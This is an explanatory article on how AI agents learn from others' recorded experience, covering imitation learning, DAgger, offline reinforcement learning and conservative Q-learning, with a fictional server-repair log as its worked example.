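# How AI agents learn from the recorded experience of others

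## What learning from recorded experience means

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, takes an action and observes the result. It can learn to act better by trial and error, using its own experience, which is the data it produces by acting and observing the results. It can also learn from recorded experience, which is any stored account of what a person or another program did in a situation and, usually, what happened as a result. An agent can use both, and researchers disagree about how much of the trial and error the records can replace.

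Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its servers. The agent inherits a log of what other people did whenever a server had a fault. They had three remedies: restarting the server, failing over (moving its work to a spare machine), and restoring it from a backup.

| Remedy | Times taken | Fault fixed | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restart | 800 | 658 | 82.25% |
| Fail-over to a spare machine | 200 | 153 | 76.5% |
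| Restore from backup | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The company and its figures are fictional, but real data centres keep such logs, and some of the research below uses them.

### What each way of learning costs

Trial and error on a live server causes downtime, and some repair attempts take far longer than others. In *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies* (2009), Shani and Meek estimated that restarting a service takes 5 seconds, rebooting a machine about 10 minutes, and re-imaging it (wiping it and reinstalling its software) about 2 hours. If all of these fail, a technician has to come, which can take two weeks according to an estimate they cite. Given these delays, they thought a data centre was unlikely to let a learning program try every action in every situation. So they designed a method that learns a better repair policy purely from the logs of an existing hand-written controller, though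 they tested it only on simulated machines.

Engineers at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, later experimented on live machines. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which host machines will soon fail, tries different preventive actions on them at random and counts how often customers' virtual machines go down. Over nine such experiments, interruptions fell by an average of 26% compared with Azure's earlier fixed rules; an ideal strategy would have cut them by 35%. Some customers get the worse action until there is enough data to tell which one is worse. Levy and colleagues justify this by arguing that, in a system this complicated, usually nobody knows whether an action works until someone tries it.

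Reading an existing log causes no downtime. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls learning from a fixed dataset attractive where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. But the learner does not know what would have followed from actions that nobody took, and, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, it cannot try them to find out. Records also become outdated. Levy and colleagues give the example of restarting, which may work well while most faults are temporary but stop being the best choice as permanent failures become more common. People also have to prepare the records. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, who built a repair system for Google's AI data centres, report in *HardwareDx* (2026) that collecting expert labels for past faults takes many months on each hardware platform.

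People face much the same trade-off. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* summarises models of cultural evolution, which predict that people should copy others when exploring for themselves is demanding or inaccurate, and explore again when their surroundings become too unpredictable. What others know may also be unreliable or may not generalise, a caution that *Utilizing social foraging as a framework to study decisions in groups* raises about foragers who watch each other.

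### Four kinds of record and two ways to use them

A trajectory is a step-by-step record of the situations, actions and results in one attempt at a task. A demonstration is a trajectory by a competent performer that someone keeps as an example to copy. It could be a record of a senior engineer's whole session, from the first alarm to a working server. A demonstration doesn't need to include a rating of how well the attempt went, because the learner assumes the performer is competent.

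A log with outcomes records many attempts, good and bad, and what followed each. The server log is one example, and Google's repair histories are another. Wen and colleagues describe each history as alternating between failed tests and repairs until the machine passes.

A case report describes one episode in words, often with the circumstances and the reasons for each decision, like an engineer's write-up of an outage. A lesson is a short general rule that someone has drawn from one or more trajectories, such as "if the disk reports errors, fail over before you restart".

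Detailed records and short ones have different uses. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares raw cases with distilled strategies. Cases keep the original link between situation and outcome, so an agent can check them, but they take up room and are harder to search efficiently. Strategies are shorter and carry over better to new tasks, but someone who reads only the strategy can't see what it is based on. The paper also describes a third type, skills, which include executable code that an agent can run and test. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, gives one reason to distil records. Such agents tend to follow successful trajectories closely, and can then go wrong when the context shifts slightly.

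Records of any kind can shape an agent's behaviour in two ways. The first is training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output, until its behaviour reflects the records. The agent then no longer needs the records themselves. The second keeps the weights fixed and has the agent search an experience store, a collection of cases, trajectories or lessons, while it works and read what it finds before it acts. People can read and edit stored text much more easily than weights. But as *From Storage to Experience* explains, experience in the weights adds no reading time and doesn't use up any of the limited amount of text the model can handle at once. Some systems alternate between the two, collecting text first and training on it later.

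Large companies and their researchers are now working on ways for agents to learn from recorded experience. In September 2026, Shivam reported in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* that Microsoft was adding "procedural memory" to its service for running agents. The software analyses past runs for successful patterns, inefficient routes and missing steps, and turns them into procedures for later runs. Microsoft's own evaluations showed a gain of about 5% on two benchmarks. Dream-RSI, a Google research system, fits neither route neatly. It replays the record of an earlier search for solutions so that researchers can test a new search strategy against the recorded results.

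### Notation

Write $s$ for the situation an agent faces, $a$ for the action it takes and $r$ for the reward, a number that scores the result. In the server log, $r=1$ if the fault went away and $r=0$ if it did not. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. A trajectory is then

$$\tau=(s_0,a_0,r_0,s_1,a_1,r_1,\dots,s_T),$$

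where the subscripts count the steps and $T$ marks the end. Each intervention in the server log is a trajectory with a single action in it.

The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, written $\pi_b$. It can be almost anything. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, fixed rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained agents. The learner often does not have $\pi_b$ and must estimate it from the log.

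The same records can be used to estimate both how often the recorders chose an action and how well the action worked when they chose it. Wen and colleagues train a separate part of their model for each estimate. One part predicts which repairs technicians will carry out, whatever the result, and another predicts whether the machine will pass its next test after a given repair.

The server totals combine all situations, so they give only overall figures, but the two estimates already disagree. The engineers restarted in about 80% of the 1,004 cases, failed over in about 20% and restored from backup in 0.4%. A learner that copied these frequencies would almost never restore a server, whereas one that chose the remedy with the highest raw success rate would restore every server, because restoring worked in all four cases where it was tried. A remedy that works 80% of the time would still succeed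 four times out of four with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%. The totals also do not show how severe each fault was, which may have influenced both the choice of remedy and its result.

### From event to learner

An agent can learn from a fault only if someone records it, someone selects the record, a store holds it and the agent uses it. Information can be lost at each step.

A record leaves out part of what happened, and what it includes may be wrong. According to *Making life better one large system at a time* (2012), Autopilot, an older Microsoft system for managing data centres, logged three things: the reports of its watchdogs (monitors that check whether a machine works), the state that the system assigned to the machine, and the repair action, which could only be rebooting, re-imaging, replacing or doing nothing. Such a log has no field for other repairs, such as somebody pushing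 a loose cable back in while walking past. Shani and Meek note that watchdogs quite often report an error on a working machine or pass a broken one. Wen and colleagues found some mis-recorded actions in Google's repair histories. They also found that when technicians reseat several parts at once (take them out and plug them back in), it is hard to tell afterwards which part was at fault.

Recorded experience is also selective. People may leave failures unreported. According to Hu and colleagues, an agent that fills its own store extracts what might be useful later instead of keeping the whole history. It therefore has to guess what will be useful. Google's team evaluates its model on a "golden set" of recent repair histories, which experts filtered to represent the most common kinds of fault, so rare faults presumably count for little in that evaluation.

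Storing records compresses them further. Hu and colleagues describe stores that merge redundant entries, resolve conflicts between entries and discard those of little use. This keeps a store searchable but risks deleting an unusual case that would have been useful. The server totals are an extreme example of compression, since they add up 1,004 interventions and leave out the date, machine and symptoms of each.

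Even a record that survives all this can mislead the learner. An agent that searches a store may not find the entry it needs, and a training method may mislabel the entries it has. For example, when a machine at Google needs two repairs before it passes its test, Wen and colleagues' training labels mark the first repair as a failure because the next test failed. The labels also give equal credit to every repair in the final round, including unnecessary ones. The team acknowledges both problems.

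In the live trials, the part of the model that identified faulty components had learned from expert labels, not from these raw outcomes. Compared with Google's hand-written rules, the system cut mean repair time by 18.3% on machines with Nvidia's H100 chips (standard error 7.6 points) and by 16.1% on machines with Google's own TPU chips (standard error 2.6 points). This is good evidence for learning from records that experts have reviewed and interpreted, but much weaker evidence for learning from the log as the technicians left it.

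### Observational learning

Psychologists call learning from others observational learning, and they distinguish copying an action from learning from its consequences. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, call the two imitation and emulation. An imitator predicts what the other will do and learns from the errors in that prediction, while an emulator watches what the other gets and revises its own estimate of what each option is worth. *Social learning in humans and other animals* uses "emulation" in another sense, to mean reaching the goal that someone else reached by means one works out for oneself. Adélie penguins learn from a consequence when they wait for the first bird to dive and follow if no predator appears. *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Albert Bandura varied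 the consequence of the same action. Children watched a video of a person attacking a doll, and then one group saw the attacker rewarded and another saw the attacker punished. Compared with children who had watched no video, those who saw the reward were more likely to attack the doll themselves, and those who saw the punishment were less likely. The distinction also matters when choosing whom to watch. In an experiment by Morishita and Suzuki's own group, participants on the whole preferred to learn from partners who explored little, and those with this preference relied mainly on imitation. Participants who preferred highly exploratory partners relied more on the partners' rewards. This makes sense because a consistent performer is easier to copy, while someone who tries many things reveals more about what each of them leads to.

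### Four views

AI researchers divide along similar lines, and they also disagree about whether records can ever be enough. Four views cover most of the ground:

- Imitating good records is enough, because an agent that reproduces what competent people did will do the job about as well as they did.
- Recorded outcomes let a learner surpass the recorders, because it can work out from a fixed log which policy would earn the most reward once in use, the problem that *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out.
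- An agent should store past cases and consult them as it works, so that it can draw on new experience without retraining.
- An agent must learn by acting for itself, because only its own actions can show it what happens in the situations it actually creates.

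## The view that imitating good records is enough

Language models are the best evidence for this view. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in text that other people wrote, and from this it gains abilities such as working out a new task from a few examples. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) write that the vast majority of a model's learning happens in this passive phase. Developers have since added more training by trial and error, but a model is already competent when that training begins because of what it learned from records. Critics argue that the supply of human data is running out.

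Those records include scientific articles and accounts of debugging, which often describe what someone changed, what happened next and why. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental for someone who only reads about them.

Imitation also doesn't need a reward, so nobody has to define success as a number. This helps when good work is easier to demonstrate than to score.

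### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation: train a model to predict what the expert did in each situation, then let it act on its own predictions. With $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i).$$

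Here $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the situation and action at step $t$ of demonstration $i$. The logarithm heavily penalizes giving a low probability to an action the expert took. Next-word prediction has the same form, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action.

The reward $r$ does not appear in the formula. A model that copied the engineers' action frequencies from the server log would fix about 81.2% of similar faults, the engineers' own rate (815 of 1,004). A model can sometimes do slightly better than the people it copies, for example by always choosing their most common action, which drops their occasional odd choices. But the objective does not train it to find a better remedy.

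The records also have to be in a form the learner can copy. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) notes that cloning almost always requires the expert's trajectories to use the same situations and actions as the learner's. An agent that can only type commands can't directly copy an engineer who reseats a cable. If the record shows only results, the learner must first infer the actions. Borsa and colleagues say this is possible in a deterministic environment if the learner can compare at least two consecutive observations.

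### How errors compound

If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it completes a 100-step task without a mistake with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises this to about 90%.

This arithmetic isn't too worrying, because the agent with the 1% error rate makes only one mistake per task on average, and many mistakes are harmless. The bigger problem is distribution shift, which the agent causes when its mistake leads to a situation the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose it moves work to a spare machine without checking it, and the spare is faulty too. The expert always checked, so no demonstration begins with two broken machines. The agent's 1% error rate was measured in situations the expert visited, so it doesn't predict how the agent will behave now.

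Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the learner makes a first mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon T$ over $T$ steps, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, the bound allows 100 extra failed steps, which is every step, so it guarantees nothing.

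Could a cleverer proof give a much better bound? Not without further assumptions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen of a program that predicts a sequence item by item. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output, so an error can persist until another one happens to cancel it. The expected number of mistakes is

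$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12,$$

which comes to about 29 for a 1% error rate over 100 items. For small $\varepsilon$ it does grow with the square of $T$.

In many tasks, though, an expert could recover quickly from a learner's mistake. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately. If the worst mistake is an unnecessary restart, which might cause a slight delay, $u$ is small. If the learner could delete the only backup and ruin everything that follows, $u$ is large. Ross and colleagues prove that if the learner has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=1$, the bound for the 100-step task falls from 100 to 1. But $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ again, and demonstrations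 alone don't ensure a low error rate in the situations the learner reaches itself.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

The obvious repair is to get the expert's advice on the situations the learner actually reaches. An early version of this idea trained a separate policy for each time step, which is impractical for long tasks. Ross and colleagues replaced it with DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which trains one policy repeatedly:

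1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a policy to copy them.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the final policy is whichever one did best in validation. The expert can also take some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues often got the best results by letting the learned policy take every action after the first round.

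Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average error that any single available policy could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds. With enough rounds (roughly proportional to $uT$), DAgger finds a policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, where the expert was a human, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a near-optimal planning program.

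This makes imitation work, but the agent can no longer learn from existing records alone. It has to act, mistakes included, and an expert has to comment on what it did. That is easy when the expert is a planning program in a video game. In a data centre, engineers would have to label situations that arose only because of the agent's mistakes.

### When task length stops mattering

In 2024, theorists showed that behavioural cloning can avoid the dependence on task length without any such help. To see why in a simple case, suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's, and that each policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation.

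Now consider a policy that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction $p$ of the expert's runs. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with all $n$ demonstrations is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Adding this up over every policy in $\Pi$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any policy that fits all the demonstrations has

$$p\le\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the total reward for a task is at most $R$, the copy gets at most $Rp$ less reward than the expert. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, $p$ is at most 1.7% for the whole task, however many steps it has.

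The older bound, which limits the damage from a given error rate per step, is still correct. The newer argument is about how low that rate will be after training on complete trajectories, since a longer demonstration tests a policy at more steps. Consistent with this argument, experiments in two simulated environments found that the gap between the copy and the expert did not grow with the length of the task, and in the Atari environment it shrank slightly.

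However, this result holds only if neither the total reward at stake nor the complexity of the set of policies grows with the number of steps. At least one policy in the set must also be able to reproduce the expert's behaviour, which may be impossible if the expert saw more than the record shows. The result gives no reassurance about an agent that really does have a 1% error rate at every step.

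### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Imitating an expert doesn't help an agent with a problem the expert never faced. Critics of imitation add that passive data show which things occur together but not which cause which, so an agent that only imitates can't know how an unfamiliar system works. Lampinen and colleagues agree that passive learning is limited in this way, but argue that a passive learner can still acquire a strategy for finding out how such a system works.

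Their argument concerns a system of variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$, some of which influence others, with no loops. An agent can intervene on a variable, written $do(X_i=x)$, which means setting it to the value $x$ and observing what changes. Suppose every demonstration has the form

$$\underbrace{do(X_1=x_1),\dots,do(X_n=x_n)}_{\text{experiment}},\;\underbrace{do(X_i=x),\dots}_{\text{pursue the goal}}$$

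In the simplest case, the experimenting part is a fixed routine, so a learner that copies it well should carry it out on a new system too. By the end of the routine, the learner has intervened on every variable and has the information it needs to act well. It can then succeed in principle, even though nobody recorded the answer for this system. Testing is needed to show whether a real network will follow the routine on an unfamiliar system and interpret results unlike any in its training.

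The researchers built a task with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new pattern of influences between the variables, with new strengths and amounts of noise. The agent could experiment for five steps, then had to make one named variable as large as possible. It learned by behavioural cloning from an expert program that intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the influences and took the best action.

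D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 causal patterns that could occur in training, though the two could be correlated because something else affected both. In the tests, D was the best variable to change in order to raise E, or lay on the path from the best variable to E. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so its design did not include any assumption that D works like the others.

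The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Simple rules of thumb would also earn some of that reward, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of four such rules. One repeated the intervention that had produced the highest value of the target, another picked the intervention that had changed the target most and reversed its direction if necessary, and two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of these rules, so it was probably using what it had learned about cause and effect from its experiments.

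The variety of the records mattered a great deal. With 428 causal patterns in training instead of 1,277, the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting. But an agent trained only on linear systems still earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

A second version of the task had ten variables, but only five mattered in any one episode. A cue indicated which five, and the expert experimented only on those. The researchers left some combinations out of training. When given one of these, the agent quickly learned to intervene once on each relevant variable and leave the rest alone, and then used the results to reach its goal. Repeating one fixed routine would have failed, so this is stronger evidence than the five-variable task that the agent had learned how to choose experiments.

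These were very good records, though. The expert was close to optimal, experimented systematically and supplied so many episodes that the agent never had to see one twice. The server log, by contrast, records engineers who were trying to get machines working again and who tried restoring from backup only four times.

### What explanations add

The researchers also used a harder environment, in which the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features was secretly relevant, and the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in that feature. It could first experiment with a magic wand that changed an object's features. During training it also had to predict short explanations, such as that the hidden feature was shape and this object was the only square one. Agents without this extra task learned and generalised much less well.

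Explanations helped even when the recorded actions and rewards did not show which feature mattered. In one set of demonstrations, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the uniquely shaped object when tested with objects that were each unique in only one feature, and explanations about colour or texture had the corresponding effect. A written case report could therefore be much more useful than a bare log, but a wrong explanation could teach the wrong rule.

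To test a language model, Lampinen and colleagues turned the task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four example games in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape, while in the test game it was a third feature. Chinchilla could experiment and then apply the result to the new feature only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and it was most reliable when they included both.

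Chinchilla had already been trained on text about colours, shapes and textures, so this result shows less than the agent experiments do about learning from demonstrations alone. The researchers also had to choose the examples carefully. For each condition, they sampled ten possible prompts and chose those that worked best on the two familiar features. The model did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the answer, and drastically worse when texture was the missing feature. The expert always tried texture last, so in that case no example showed more than one failed experiment. An efficient expert's records can therefore be poor examples to imitate, because they don't show what to do when several attempts fail.

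### The need to intervene

All of these experimenting agents depended on being able to intervene after training. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by removing the experimenting phase from both training and testing in the five-variable task. Some agents went straight to the goal, while others could first watch the variables change but not intervene. The agents that watched did better than those that didn't, but both groups did much worse than agents that could experiment.

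These agents do need experience of their own, but they need it during the task instead of during training, and their weights can stay fixed while they get it. Experimenting may carry little risk on a test server, but every experiment on a live server risks downtime, the problem that made learning from records attractive.

The team also acknowledges that its causal systems were small and had no loops, and that its agents had few possible actions, so it is an open question whether the approach works in more realistic settings. They add that active learning can be substantially more effective than passive learning, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies.

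### Demonstrations in more recent agents

As mentioned earlier, language-model agents tend to follow successful trajectories too closely. This resembles the older problem of compounding error, but it can start with the task itself, before the agent has made any mistake.

Some researchers now use demonstrations to judge an agent's actions rather than to give it actions to copy. In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) start with videos of expert play that don't record which buttons the player pressed, so there are no actions to clone. They shuffle the frames and train a vision-language model to put them back in order. The model then ranks recent frames of the agent's own play by how far along the task they seem to be. The agent learns which actions to take by trial and error, and it gets a higher reward the closer this ranking is to the true order of the frames.

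On Game Boy games and simulated control tasks, this did as well as or better than earlier ways of getting a reward from video. But the judge was also unreliable in unfamiliar situations. A judge trained on the first level of the puzzle game *Catrap* ordered frames from that level well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. On the third level its correlation was −0.12, so its ranking was not useful.

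## The view that recorded outcomes let a learner surpass the recorders

Unlike behavioural cloning, which ignores any rewards in the log, offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of actions and rewards, with no new interaction. The engineers in the server log sometimes chose well and sometimes badly, and the log shows what happened each time. A learner that can tell good choices from bad ones could keep only the good ones and do better than any of the engineers.

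### How a learner values an action

Many of these methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each trajectory in the server log has only one action, so $Q$ is the chance that a remedy fixes the fault. One part of Google's repair model makes this kind of estimate.

In longer tasks, an action also matters for what it makes possible later. The best achievable values satisfy

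$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes how to turn this equation into a learning method. Applied to a log, it works like this:

1. Start with any guess for $Q$.
2. For each recorded step $(s,a,r,s')$, compute a target $y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.
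3. Adjust $Q$ so that $Q(s,a)$ is as close as possible to the targets across the whole log.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $Q$ settles, then use the policy that picks the action with the highest $Q$ in each situation.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

Suppose the company also has records of two longer repairs, and the reward is minus the minutes of downtime. One engineer found a server unresponsive, ran a 10-minute test that revealed a disk error, and re-imaged the machine, which took 120 minutes. Another engineer waited 60 minutes for a colleague, who found the same disk error, and then failed over in 5 minutes. The repairs took 130 and 65 minutes in total.

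With $\gamma=1$, failing over after finding a disk error has a value of −5 and re-imaging has a value of −120. The value of running the test at the start is therefore $-10+\max(-5,-120)=-15$. The learned policy runs the test and then fails over, which takes 15 minutes, although neither engineer used this combination. A policy cloned from the two engineers might produce the same combination by chance, but its training would not favor it.

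This works only if both repairs passed through the same situation. If one disk error was milder and the log doesn't mention it, the 5-minute estimate may be wrong for the other.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested whether learners can join trajectories in practice. A simulated walking robot had to reach a goal in a maze, which it could do well only by combining parts of poor routes. On four medium and large mazes, behavioural cloning scored zero. The team's own method, explained below, scored 61.2 and 53.7 on the medium mazes but only 15.8 and 14.9 on the large ones.

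### Why the simple method fails

Taking the maximum in step 2 causes the problem. Some estimates are too high by luck, and the maximum tends to be one of those. In the server log, the highest estimate is for restoring from backup, and it is based on only four cases.

More options make this worse. Suppose ten unusual remedies each really work half the time, and the engineers tried each one four times. The chance that at least one has a perfect record is $1-(15/16)^{10}$, about 48%. Rarely tried actions are the most likely to have such misleading averages.

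In longer tasks, the inflated value also goes into the targets for earlier actions, so the error spreads backwards. A neural network will give a value to an action that nobody took in a given situation. An agent that can act would correct the estimate by trying the action, but an offline learner can't.

Kumar and colleagues measured how far the predicted value of a learned policy exceeded its true value on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. They tested a common safeguard, which is to train several $Q$-functions and use the lowest estimate. With two $Q$-functions, the predictions were too high by about 3.7 million, 15 million and 26 trillion. With twenty, they were still too high by between about 2,500 and 885,000.

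### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner values each action at the low end of what the data allow. For the server log, it could use a one-sided 95% lower bound on each remedy's success rate:

| Remedy | Fixed | Share fixed | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restart | 658 of 800 | 82.25% | about 80% |
| Fail-over | 153 of 200 | 76.5% | about 71% |
| Restore from backup | 4 of 4 | 100% | about 47% |

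The bound for restoring is about 47%, the solution to $p^4=0.05$. A remedy with a lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of working four times out of four. The bounds for the other remedies are much closer to their averages because the engineers tried them far more often.

The pessimistic learner therefore always restarts. If the recorded success rates hold for future faults, it will fix 82.25% of them, compared with the engineers' 81.2%. The gain is only about one percentage point because the engineers already restarted most of the time. To gain much more from these remedies, the learner would need to know each fault's symptoms so it could match the remedy to the fault.

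Pessimism can also keep an agent from learning that an action works well. Restoring a server might work 95% of the time, but it would need 14 successes in 14 attempts before its lower bound overtook that of restarting, and an agent that never restores a server will never collect that evidence.

### Conservative Q-learning

It's hard to calculate such bounds when the situations are images or sensor readings, since the exact same situation may never occur twice. Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning, instead adds a penalty when it adjusts $Q$ in step 3:

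$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_D\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $D$ is the log, $\pi$ is the policy the learner is considering, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The part in large brackets lowers the values of actions $\pi$ would take and raises the values of actions the recorders took. The last part keeps $Q$ close to the targets. For actions that are common in the log, the lowering and raising nearly cancel, while the values of rare actions fall.

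In the server log, the result is easy to work out. For a policy that always takes action $a$, the minimum is at

$$Q(a)=\bar r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{1}{\pi_b(a)}-1\right),$$

where $\bar r(a)$ is the average recorded reward and $\pi_b(a)$ is the share of cases in which the engineers took that action. With $\alpha=0.01$, restarting gets a value of 0.820, failing over 0.725 and restoring −1.5. The last number makes no sense as a success rate, but it puts restoring at the bottom. If $\alpha$ were below about 0.0007, restoring would still come first.

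This penalty depends on an action's share of the log. Four thousand successful restores in a log of about a million cases would incur the same penalty as four in a log of 1,004, although they are much better evidence. The larger the log, therefore, the smaller $\alpha$ should be.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. Their proof covers tables of values, linear models and some neural networks, but they left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. In the hopping-robot tests, the estimates were too low by 43, 11 and 7, an improvement on errors in the millions.

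Whether learning from recorded outcomes beats imitation depends on the records. On a dataset that mixed expert and random behaviour in a simulated walking task, conservative Q-learning scored 91.1 and behavioural cloning 0.7. When all the data came from an expert at a simulated running task, cloning scored slightly higher, 107.0 against 104.8. On human demonstrations of a pen-handling task with a simulated robotic hand, two versions of conservative Q-learning scored 37.5 and 55.8, compared with 34.4 for cloning, but on another dataset for the same task cloning scored about 17 points higher. Recorded outcomes seem most useful when the records include both good and bad performers, because copying all of them is then a poor strategy.

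The penalty also keeps the learner close to the recorders' behavior, even when that behavior was random. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated movement tasks as the share of random data rose.

### Evaluating a policy from someone else's log

Before using a new policy on live servers, the company would want to estimate how well it will work. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. One method gives each recorded result a weight:

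$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i.$$

Results count for more if the new policy would take the recorded action more often than the recorders did, and for less if the policy would take that action less often.

In the 1,000 cases where the engineers chose a restart or a fail-over, they failed over 20% of the time. If the new policy is "always fail over", each fail-over gets a weight of $1/0.2=5$, each restart gets a weight of zero, and the estimate is $153\times5/1{,}000=76.5\%$. If the new policy chooses each remedy half the time, the weights are 0.625 for a restart and 2.5 for a fail-over, and the estimate is 79.4%.

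Simple averages would give the same answers, because the calculation uses one overall probability for every fault. Reweighting is more useful when the log records symptoms and the engineers' choices depended on them. Fail-overs then count for more in situations where the engineers seldom chose them. The method can't correct for a hidden confounder, such as a symptom that influenced the engineers but is missing from the log.

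In longer tasks, the weights for all the steps multiply. If a new policy always takes an action that the recorders took 20% of the time, only about one ten-step trajectory in 9.8 million would match it throughout, and that trajectory would have a weight of 9.8 million. An ordinary log probably contains no such trajectory, and the estimate is then zero, however good the policy is. Other methods estimate how often each policy reaches each situation. Kumar and colleagues note that these methods typically have less variance but more bias.

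### How much the log must cover

Both learning and evaluation depend on coverage, which is how well the recorded situations and actions include those the learner will need to judge. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common ways to define it. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ reaches situation $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $\pi^*$ now stand for the best possible policy. Then the two definitions are

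$$c_{\text{all}}=\min_{s,a}d^{\pi_b}(s,a),\qquad c_{\text{best}}=\min_{s,a:\,d^{\pi^*}(s,a)>0}\frac{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}.$$

A high $c_{\text{all}}$ means that the recorders often took every action in every situation. A high $c_{\text{best}}$ means only that they often took the actions the best policy would take. In the server log, $c_{\text{all}}$ is 0.4%, the share of restores. If restarting is the best remedy, $c_{\text{best}}$ is about 80%, but if restoring is best, it is also 0.4%. Which remedy is best is unknown in advance.

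Earlier theorists had shown that, for tasks of $T$ steps, a learner needs a number of trajectories roughly proportional to $T^3/(c_{\text{all}}\varepsilon^2)$, where $c_{\text{all}}$ measures coverage and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. This number looks manageable unless coverage is tiny. Xiao and colleagues asked how many trajectories a learner needs if whoever collects the data must choose the behaviour policy before knowing anything about the environment and can't change it during collection.

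With $S$ situations, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, they proved that some environments require a number of trajectories at least proportional to

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,T)}\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. No learning method can avoid this.

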